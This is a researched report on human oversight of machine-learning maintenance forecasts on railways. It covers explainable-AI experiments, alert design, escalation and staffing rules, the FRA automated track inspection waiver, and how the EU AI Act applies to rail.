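The best test on industrial work is in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). The participants were 48 workers, the whole available workforce of one shift at a Siemens electronics factory. Each worker judged 200 product images in 35 minutes, with a picture of a faultless product for comparison and an AI quality score from 0 to 100. In a second experiment with partly the same design, 113 radiologists judged 50 chest X-rays each. In both experiments, one group saw only the score and the other also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the areas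 that influenced the score.

| Measure | Factory, score only | Factory, score and heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct AI predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

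Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of defective items that people caught and the share of good items that they passed. Factory workers with heatmaps scored much higher on this measure than those without, and took no longer over each image, about five seconds. They followed more of the AI's correct predictions and overruled more of its wrong ones.

The AI alone scored 95.6%, so workers with heatmaps barely improved on it, and those with only the score made its results worse. The AI's error rates imply that it was wrong on between 3 and 14 of the 200 images, so the finding about wrong predictions is based on few examples, even though many workers judged them.

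The radiologists' results were more mixed. With heatmaps, the radiologists were more accurate overall but overruled fewer of the AI's wrong predictions. The heatmaps seem to have made them agree with the AI more often, whether or not it was right. One possible reason for the difference is that a factory worker could compare the highlighted spot with a picture of a faultless product, while a radiologist had no picture of the patient's lungs when healthy.

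Other research has found the same risk. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a study by Bansal and colleagues in which over 1,500 participants accepted more of an AI's recommendations when each came with an explanation, even if the recommendation was wrong. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) reviews the literature and concludes that the effects of explanations vary with the task and the type of explanation. It also warns that people's impressions of an explanation do not necessarily match how much it helps them.

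For a point machine, the closest equivalent to the Siemens display would highlight the unusual part of the power curve and draw the machine's normal curve behind it. A technician could then check whether the curve is unusual. Neither curve would show whether the machine will fail within a month, so the Siemens result supports using explanations for diagnosis more than for forecasting.

Developers often claim that a model is understandable without testing whether it improves decisions. *Scalable and Data-Driven Decision Support in the Maintenance, Repair, and Overhaul Process* (2026) treats its requirement for human-understandable results as met by the design of its model, which uses decision trees. Its developers worked closely with engineers, but a person can follow every branch of a tree and still make a worse decision. *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision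 Making* (2025) reports that very few user studies in its field, business process prediction, examine how effective explanations are.

### What the Porto metro explanations contain

García-Méndez and colleagues built explanations into their model of the Porto metro's air-supply units. The model is a forest of 50 decision trees that vote on whether a reading is normal or shows one of three faults. To explain a result, a program follows the reading's path through the trees, counts how often each feature appears, and lists the five most frequent.

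A template turns these into text. In the published example, the first part lists features such as a frequency measure of reservoir pressure over a time window, which would mean little to most maintenance staff. The second part is more useful because it describes a pressure sensor that has behaved abnormally for more than 30 minutes, lists other sensors with unusual readings, and gives a diagnosis of an air leak in the air dryer. A dashboard shows the value and status of the main features, with plots of normal and abnormal behaviour.

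A technician could use this to decide which part to examine first, but the example gives no probability or time to failure. The training label also covered both the two hours before a fault and the fault itself, so the technician cannot tell from the message whether the leak is coming or has already started.

The counting method can also miss features with low values, because at each branch of a tree, the published procedure records a feature only if its value is above the branch's threshold. If the average pressure is unusually low, as it might be during a leak, it can decide the result without appearing in the explanation.

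García-Méndez and colleagues also describe "causal" patterns for each fault, such as high oil temperature for the air-dryer leak. The data contain only one example of each fault. If the oil was hot that day for another reason, the model could have learned to associate heat with leaks, and the explanation would contain the same mistake.

García-Méndez and colleagues report no test with maintenance staff. They say the explanations help staff make decisions, shorten diagnosis and increase confidence in the system, but their experiments measured only how well the model classified readings. They plan to collect productivity data from the operator. A direct test would show technicians the same alerts, some of them wrong, with and without the explanation, and count the correct diagnoses.

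### Ranking and grouping on screen

If crews can visit only some of the machines with alerts, the order of the list may determine which ones they visit. Sorting by probability is simple but can send crews to machines with lower expected losses. Suppose machine A has a 40% chance of failing and a failure would cost 3,000, while machine B has a 10% chance and a failure would cost 50,000. A ranks first by probability, but the expected loss is 1,200 for A and 5,000 for B. With one crew available, the railway should send it to B.

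A planner can check such a ranking only if the list shows both figures. The estimated cost may be out of date, for example because a timetable change has made B's junction much quieter, but a planner who sees only B's position in the list has no reason to question that estimate.

Grouping repeated alerts slows the rate at which new lines appear without removing any information. Stanton et al., in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, showed people alarm information at intervals of one, four or eight seconds and varied the share of alarms that were targets. The interval affected how well people detected the targets, but the share did not. This gives some support to grouping, although the experiment tested whether people noticed a target, which is easier than deciding whether a forecast is right.

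Stanton et al. recommend defining alarms better and improving their presentation, instead of blocking alarms that have already gone off. A good display might group the alerts from one point machine on a single line, with the number of alerts and the time of the latest. An alert that suggests a different fault should start a separate line, so that an alert about an obstacle is not hidden among 12 about friction.

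### Asking for a judgement before showing the forecast

A technician who reads "friction" before looking at the power curve may look mainly for signs of friction. *Modeling Responses to Alarm Systems* (2022) analysed this kind of effect with a drift diffusion model, which assumes that people gradually gather evidence until they have enough for one answer. People needed less evidence to agree with the alarm system than to disagree with it. Asking technicians for their own judgement before they see the system's output should remove this bias, at least from their initial answer.

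The evidence that judging before seeing a forecast improves final decisions is only suggestive. It comes from comparing the tumour-cell and West Point experiments, where people answered first, with the mammogram experiment, but the tasks, participants and measures also differed. To test whether the order matters, researchers would have to randomly assign people to judge before or after seeing the same forecasts.

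Judging first could also make people stubborn, and rejecting correct advice was already the more common mistake in the West Point experiment. If the model is much better than the technician, sticking to a first judgement could do more harm than good.

If the queue contains only machines with alerts, the technician already knows that the model has classified each one as faulty. Mixing in some curves without alerts would hide the model's classification but add work. With 104 alerts a day and two minutes for each initial judgement, the alerts alone would take about three and a half hours a day. A railway might therefore ask for initial judgements only on expensive decisions and a random sample of the others.

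### One alert, written twice

The first version of this invented alert contains only a deterioration label:

> Points 214B: deteriorating

The second gives a technician something to check and a planner something to compare:

> Points 214B are rated amber, with about a 20% chance of failure within 30 days. The motor is using more power than normal in the middle of each movement (highlighted on the curve, with this machine's normal curve behind it). The likely cause is friction, but an obstacle is possible. The extra power first appeared on 3 September and has grown since. No crew has worked here since then. Of 20 earlier machines with similar curves, 3 failed within 30 days, 12 kept working, and crews repaired 5 first. The line next closes on Tuesday night.

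Only the amber grade and the highlighted curve have direct support from experiments on decisions, and both experiments involved other kinds of work.

| Element | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Amber grade | Wiczorek and colleagues found fewer unnecessary repairs but no significant change in misses. Zhou found worse performance with a 90% accurate aid. |
| Highlighted curve beside a normal one | Senoner and colleagues found better decisions with heatmaps. Factory workers overruled more wrong predictions, but radiologists overruled fewer. |
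| Chance of failure and period | The cost rule requires both. Wiczorek and colleagues told students the share of true alerts for each colour, but did not test a figure on each alert. |
| Start date, nearby work and similar cases | Railway staff looked for such facts in the British field studies, which did not measure whether having them on screen improves decisions. |
| Next closure of the line | A planner needs it to choose a date. In Dadashi's experiment, only one student in 11 used the train's route to plan ahead. |

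The wind-alarm times are a reason to show only the first line of the fuller message on the main screen and leave the rest one click away. Reading the whole message might take a technician an extra 12 seconds, as it did for the students clearing alarms at level 3. That delay matters when a train is approaching a gale, but it makes little difference to a decision about whether to send a crew on Tuesday night.

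## What rules, staffing and authority does human oversight need?

A technician can read the fuller message about Points 214B and agree with it, but still be unable to get the work done because no crew is free and nobody has said who decides what happens next. Working rules have to assign that decision before the alert arrives. No trial seems to have compared such rules for machine-learning forecasts on a railway. The evidence comes from accident investigations, expert interviews, legal texts and an American dispute about automated track measurement, which compares readings with fixed limits rather than making forecasts.

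### What to settle for each class of alert

The rule must specify who receives the alert, how soon they must respond, what evidence allows a case to wait, who may slow or stop trains, and when the case goes to someone more senior. The table shows an invented rule for three classes.

| | Danger now | Failure likely within days | Failure possible within weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | A bearing close to failure | Points that need a second attempt to move | Motor power that is slowly rising |
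| Who receives it | Train crew and control desk together | Maintenance technician on shift | Maintenance technician on shift, then the planner |
| Time to respond | At once | 30 minutes | By the end of the shift |
| What lets it wait | Nothing | A crew's inspection | A checked power curve and no second sign of trouble |
| Who may slow or stop trains | The crew or the desk | The technician, through the signaller | The technician, if the case gets worse |
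| When it escalates | The train has not begun to stop within a minute | No crew can attend within two hours | New evidence appears, or the planned visit is cancelled |

The rule must also cover unanswered alerts. Washington's software deleted unacknowledged track-circuit alarms after 60 seconds, and Norfolk Southern's procedure did not cover what to do if its analyst failed to respond. Under a safer rule, an unanswered alert would go to the next named person, and for the most dangerous class of alert, the crew would have to stop without waiting for the desk.

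Deadlines also need a clear starting point. In the waiver that lets American railroads replace some visual track inspections, the Federal Railroad Administration (2025) gives them 24 hours to protect trains from most defects that automated measurement finds. The 24 hours start only when a qualified employee has validated the data, which the railroad must do "promptly" but with no fixed time limit. If validation takes two days, the railroad can have three days from the measurement to protect trains.

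Staff may also need authority to act before a reading reaches its limit. In a 2026 rule on track geometry, the Federal Railroad Administration says it expects inspectors to do this if they are concerned the track may get worse before the next inspection. The inspector is then making a forecast and can act on it without an alert.

### Points 214B on a Friday night

Suppose the alert for Points 214B, which forecasts a 20% chance of failure within 30 days, arrives at 11:40 pm on a Friday. One technician is on shift. The only crew is repairing a broken rail and will not be free until 5 am.

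The technician checks the curve, confirms that no work nearby explains it and finds that the points still move in the normal six seconds. The line closes on Tuesday night, four days away. If the risk is spread evenly over the 30 days, the chance of a failure before then is about 3%. With a loss of 20,000 per failure, waiting costs about 600 on average. Calling out another crew tonight would cost 1,500 more than a visit on Tuesday, so the technician books the Tuesday visit and logs the reason for waiting and the conditions that would require an earlier visit.

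At 3:10 am, two movements take nine seconds each, and the signaller reports that the points needed a second attempt, so the case moves up a class. If the chance of failure before Tuesday is now 50%, waiting has an expected cost of 10,000, and a call-out is clearly worth the money.

The technician should not take the crew off the broken rail, because the rail could derail a train. When points fail to reach their position, the signal normally stays at red, so the failure mainly causes delay. The technician therefore asks the signaller to leave the points set for the main line, so that most trains can run without the points being moved, and phones the on-call manager to request a crew from the next depot. The manager does not answer. After 15 minutes, the rule allows the technician to order the call-out alone, up to a spending limit. The crew arrives at 4:45, before the first train that needs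 the other route.

The rule that a crew must attend within two hours would have been useless on its own that night. Without authority to spend up to a set limit, the technician would have been responsible for the points but unable to do anything about them. At the change of shift, the next technician needs the log to know that the Tuesday booking no longer applies.

### How many people does a desk need?

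Average workload is a poor guide to staffing because alerts arrive unevenly. Norfolk Southern's analyst received about 300 alerts in a 12-hour shift. If each took two minutes, an assumed figure, they would fill 10 of the 12 hours. Even with two hours to spare, if alerts arrived at random, the average alert would wait five minutes before the analyst looked at it. A second analyst would cut that wait to well under half a minute. This calculation treats every alert as equally urgent and allows for no breaks or phone calls.

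Inspectors in the field can be overloaded too. After an Amtrak derailment killed three people at Joplin, Montana, in 2021, NTSB found that the track owner's inspector had probably missed defects because of his workload. According to The Independent's *Rail regulators accused of ignoring safety recommendations after shocking number of accidents*, NTSB also criticised FRA for not setting the rules on inspectors' workloads that the board had repeatedly recommended.

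### Can a human check become a formality?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) examines 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms used by governments, and argues that such policies have two flaws. First, experiments suggest that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require, because they follow wrong advice, reject good advice and struggle to tell the two apart. Second, the policies give agencies a reason to adopt faulty systems, since a person is supposed to catch the errors, and they shift responsibility for those errors from the agency and the developer to that person.

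Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, then show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public review. By the same standard, a railway that wants to cite technicians' approval as a safeguard would first have to test whether they catch wrong forecasts.

The track workers' union, the Brotherhood of Maintenance of Way Employes Division (BMWED), makes a related argument in *AAR Told Congress to Follow the Data. We Did* (2026). It says automated inspection takes decisions about priority away from the inspector at the track and gives them to managers working from computer-generated reports. Together, the two arguments imply that authority can move up to managers while the person who signed the record is still blamed for a missed defect.

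The counterargument is that trained staff use knowledge that a model lacks. The planner who doubted the wedges under a clamped rail arranged extra inspections, and at Rosslyn two operators braked for trains that the signalling had failed to detect. Green's evidence also mostly concerns decisions about people, such as those based on predictions of reoffending, where the person checking often has little more information than the algorithm. A railway technician can get more information by replaying a power curve, phoning the signaller or sending someone to look.

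But these are individual successes, and nobody counted how often local knowledge misled staff. The technician who believed that 90% of what the fault systems showed was false was also relying on local knowledge.

A railway could test the disagreement by randomly assigning alerts to two kinds of review. In one, staff would approve or reject the forecast under normal time pressure. In the other, they would have ten minutes, access to the work log and the signaller, and authority to order a visit or slow trains. Engineers would then inspect a sample of the machines from both groups to identify wrong forecasts. If the second group caught many more of these without rejecting more correct ones, the weakness would lie in the working conditions, which a railway could fix. If both groups did equally badly, Green's criticism would apply even to well-supported staff.

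The test should also record why staff overruled each wrong forecast. If the reason was usually a crew working nearby, engineers could add the work schedule to the model, and the advantage of having a person check would shrink. If the reason was usually something like the wedges, that advantage would probably last.

Existing records can show what happened when staff asked for trains to slow down or stop. If managers usually refused, or if staff never asked, staff may have authority under the rules but not in practice.

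### What makes maintenance staff accept advice?

Staff can also make a forecasting system useless by ignoring it. *Predictive maintenance for industry 5.0* (2022), by researchers at Eindhoven University of Technology, notes that maintenance decision-makers often refuse to use advice from such systems. The researchers drew ten propositions about behaviour from earlier research on how people accept new systems. They then held long interviews with experts from universities and industry, asking whether each proposition was relevant to predictive maintenance.

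The study identifies four things that help people adopt a system: the decision-maker's trust in the model or its maker, control over the decision, enough mental capacity to deal with the advice, and a sensible division of decisions within the organisation. At Points 214B, the spending limit gave the technician control, and the rule about who could order a crew divided the decisions. If the same technician had received 300 alerts that night, they would have had little mental capacity for each one.

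Experts' agreement that a factor is relevant doesn't show how much changing it would help, and the study is not specific to railways. It also concerns acceptance rather than good judgement. A technician may accept a system because its forecasts are good or because agreeing is the quickest way to clear the queue. Control is the most useful of the four factors here because the power to reject a forecast makes people more willing to use the system and lets them correct it.

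Railway research has paid less attention to rules, staffing and authority than to the models. In *Towards Smart Maintenance*, a Delft master's thesis, Foeken (2024) classified 141 articles on predictive maintenance in railways and found that 58% were technical and 18% managerial. Foeken recommends training employees to interpret the data and use them in decisions.

### What investigators asked for after East Palestine

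At the time of the East Palestine derailment, American railroads installed hot-bearing detectors voluntarily and chose their own alarm thresholds, as Roll Call's *NTSB says bad sensor, poor response worsened East Palestine wreck* (2024) explains. NTSB asked FRA to set minimum standards for the equipment. FreightWaves' *NTSB issues 31 new recommendations in wake of East Palestine wreck* reports that FRA was to research the detectors first and then set requirements for temperature thresholds, spacing, installation and maintenance. NTSB also asked for rules on how railroads respond to warnings of bearing failure, such as the Salem alert, after which nobody was required to stop the train.

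Progressive Railroading reports that FRA regulated detectors only where they connected to a signalling system, but promised to use its existing powers "aggressively". The agency had named inadequate staffing as a possible factor in the accident.

Progress has been slow. In May 2026, NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, wrote to a House committee about recommendations still open three years after the derailment, according to *Three years after Norfolk Southern train disaster, finish job on rail safety*, an opinion article by an East Palestine resident (Allison, 2026). The Independent reports that FRA had fully implemented only five of the 81 recommendations NTSB made to it between 2015 and 2024. FRA said it was acting, or planning to act, on more than 70% of the 102 that remained open.

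On 21 May 2026, the same committee voted 54 to 11 to add the Railway Safety Act to a large transport bill. The act would require better wayside detection, stronger inspections and two-person crews on freight trains, according to FreightWaves' *AAR slams “hypocrisy” as Trump-backed rail safety measure is included*. The Association of American Railroads (AAR), which represents the large freight railroads, objected that many of the act's provisions had no proven safety benefit and said 2025 had been the industry's safest year on several measures. By early November, the full House had neither debated nor voted on the bill. In *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, written for a transport campaign group, Davis (2026) thought a vote was unlikely in the fewer than 20 working days left before the new Congress.

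### Replacing some track inspections with measurement

American rules require people to inspect most busy main lines by eye twice a week. Automated track inspection uses lasers and cameras on trains to measure track geometry, such as the distance between the rails and their relative height. In April 2025, the Association of American Railroads asked to cut visual inspections to two a month if railroads also measured track geometry monthly. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) had allowed BNSF, a large freight railroad, to try a similar arrangement in 2021 but later resisted expanding it. A federal appeals court found FRA's reasoning "arbitrary and capricious", according to *Automated Track Inspection Goes National*, published by the Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure, a think tank that favours the technology.

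On 5 December 2025, FRA granted a narrower five-year waiver. It lets railroads cut visual inspections to one a week if they measure the track at least monthly. If a defect appears at a random time, the average wait for the next visual inspection rises from under two days to three and a half. Under AAR's proposal, the average would have been more than a week.

The waiver also requires a qualified person to review all the data and staff to verify every defect at the track. Once a reviewer validates one of the most serious defects, staff must immediately protect trains from it. If a group of lines has more than 2 defects per 100 miles tested, or more than 0.1 serious ones, the railroad must return to two visual inspections a week on that group. That safeguard depends on staffing, because a railroad that has let its inspectors go could not restore the inspections by the following week.

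Union Pacific began using the waiver on 29 March 2026, and BNSF began using it on part of its network on 5 April. CSX followed on 1 July and Norfolk Southern on 2 August. BMWED expected nearly a third of the large freight railroads' track miles to be under the waiver from July.

The railroads mostly count the defects found, while the unions count the types of defect that machines can detect. The Association of American Railroads' *Enhancing Rail Safety Through Automated Track Inspections* (2025) claims that, in one test, automated inspection found 200 times as many defects as visual inspection. Trains' *Federal court orders FRA to allow BNSF Railway to expand track inspection* reports that BNSF told FRA that automated systems found 99.5% of its geometry defects in 2019, or about 199 for every one found by other means. In reply, the submission to FRA by SMART-TD (2025), a union of train crews,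 quotes BMWED's president as saying that inspectors look for 27 types of defect and that machines can detect only about 27% of those types. That percentage does not measure how common or how dangerous each type is.

BMWED's summary of the data that two railroads submitted before starting makes the disagreement clearer.

| Railroad | Defects found by inspectors | Geometry defects among them | Defects found automatically |
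|---|---|---|---|
| BNSF | 7,142 | 156 | 719 |
| Union Pacific | 645 | 16 | 35 |

If all the automated findings were geometry defects, the machines found 4.6 times as many geometry defects as BNSF's inspectors did, and 2.2 times as many as Union Pacific's. But about 98% of the defects inspectors found were of other kinds, such as faults in ties, fasteners or joints. BNSF's inspectors also found at least 42 of the most serious geometry defects, while the machines found 10. Each method therefore catches defects that the other misses, and the totals don't measure how many derailments either method would prevent.

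AAR agrees that people are better at inspecting switches and vegetation. It argues for fewer visits partly because inspectors get injured walking the track and driving along it. BMWED says the first reports contain no data showing fewer injuries, and FRA made reporting that benefit optional.

BMWED's figures for the first month under the waiver show that inspectors found far more defects than automated systems did, but the figures are inconsistent. Its letter of 10 June gives about 3,573 defects found by people and 454 found automatically. Its website lists 2,560 and 157 for BNSF and about 610 and 90 for Union Pacific, which add up to only 3,170 and 247. The union also says inspectors found some defects after a measuring train had passed. Those defects may have been of a kind the train cannot measure, or may have developed later.

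Three Union Pacific routes exceeded the limit for serious defects in the first month, according to BMWED, but this may be less serious than it sounds. Union Pacific divided about 2,200 miles of track into ten groups, which average 220 miles each. In a group of that size, one serious defect in a monthly run gives a rate of 0.45 per 100 miles, more than four times the limit. The limit is strict for small groups, which makes it a cautious safeguard but a noisy measure of track condition.

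In September, Union Pacific's *What Data Shows About Modern Track Inspections and Rail Safety* (2026) reported no track-caused derailments on its waiver routes. BMWED had reported three derailments there by June without giving their causes, so both statements could be true. Union Pacific also says that routine maintenance could safely deal with 96% of the defects that inspectors found. If that share applies to the 2,100 conditions it says inspectors have found since March, about 84 needed more urgent action.

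The lack of derailments is weak evidence that fewer visual inspections are safe. Derailments are rare, and Union Pacific says it still inspects more often than the waiver requires. As the Federal Railroad Administration points out, data from a railroad that has not reduced visual inspections cannot show that reducing them is safe. Union Pacific reports covering more than 29,000 track miles in June. If those were all visual inspections on the waiver routes, it inspected each mile about three times a week. But BMWED says it has confirmation that Union Pacific cut visual inspections to one a week, so the mileage may include other inspections or routes.

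The unions' argument has the same problem. Norfolk Southern trains derailed near Altoona, Pennsylvania, on 11 August and 23 October, after the railroad's waiver took effect. But the railroad says it has not reduced visual inspections in that region, as the Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026) reports. If so, fewer inspections cannot explain those derailments.

FRA will decide after the first year whether to consider further reductions. A fair comparison would randomly assign similar lines to either one or two visual inspections a week, measure all of them monthly, and count the serious defects found late under each schedule. BMWED supports the Secure Tracks Act, a bill that would require two visual inspections a week.

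### Does the EU AI Act require oversight of rail forecasts?

Article 14 of the AI Act, which covers human oversight, requires designers of "high-risk" systems to let people understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. The article does not apply directly to most railways. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

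Annex III lists uses that can make a system high-risk. Its entry on critical infrastructure covers safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, but does not mention rail traffic.

The other route is through product law. Annex I lists European product laws, and its Section B includes Directive 2016/797 on the interoperability of the rail system. Under Article 2(2), only a few provisions of the AI Act apply to high-risk systems in products covered by Section B, and Article 14 is not among them. Article 106 instead amends the rail directive so that the European Commission must take the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight, into account when it adopts detailed rail rules that concern AI safety components. Article 14's requirements could therefore apply to railways later, through rail-specific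 technical rules.

Many health forecasts may fall outside even this. A safety component performs a safety function, or endangers people or property if it fails. A model that helps a planner choose between two visits to a slow point machine probably isn't one, but a model that replaces bearing inspections might be. Metros can also fall outside the rail directive, so their systems need a separate check. AI that a railway used to monitor and evaluate its technicians could come under a different entry in Annex III, on the management of workers.

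*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. Article 14 does not become directly binding on rail products in Section B of Annex I on either date.

### What rail safety law already asks

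Railways in Europe and Britain have duties that apply whether or not a system uses AI. The common safety method for risk assessment, Regulation 402/2013, requires railways to assess the risks of any significant change to their equipment, operations or organisation. Britain kept a version after leaving the EU, and its rail safety regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, publishes guidance on it.

To judge whether a change is significant, the railway considers the worst credible result of a failure, how new and complex the change is, and whether it could monitor and reverse the change. Adding a forecast to a technician's screen might not count as significant, since the railway can switch the forecast off. Cutting inspections because of the forecast is harder to reverse once experienced inspectors have left.

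A second European regulation, 2018/762, sets requirements for safety management systems, under which railways must use recognised human-factors methods and take account of what people can and cannot do when they design equipment, tasks and working conditions. These requirements apply to a desk where one person receives 300 alerts a shift, although they were not written for machine learning. A railway that relied on that person as a safeguard would have to explain how one person could handle that many alerts.
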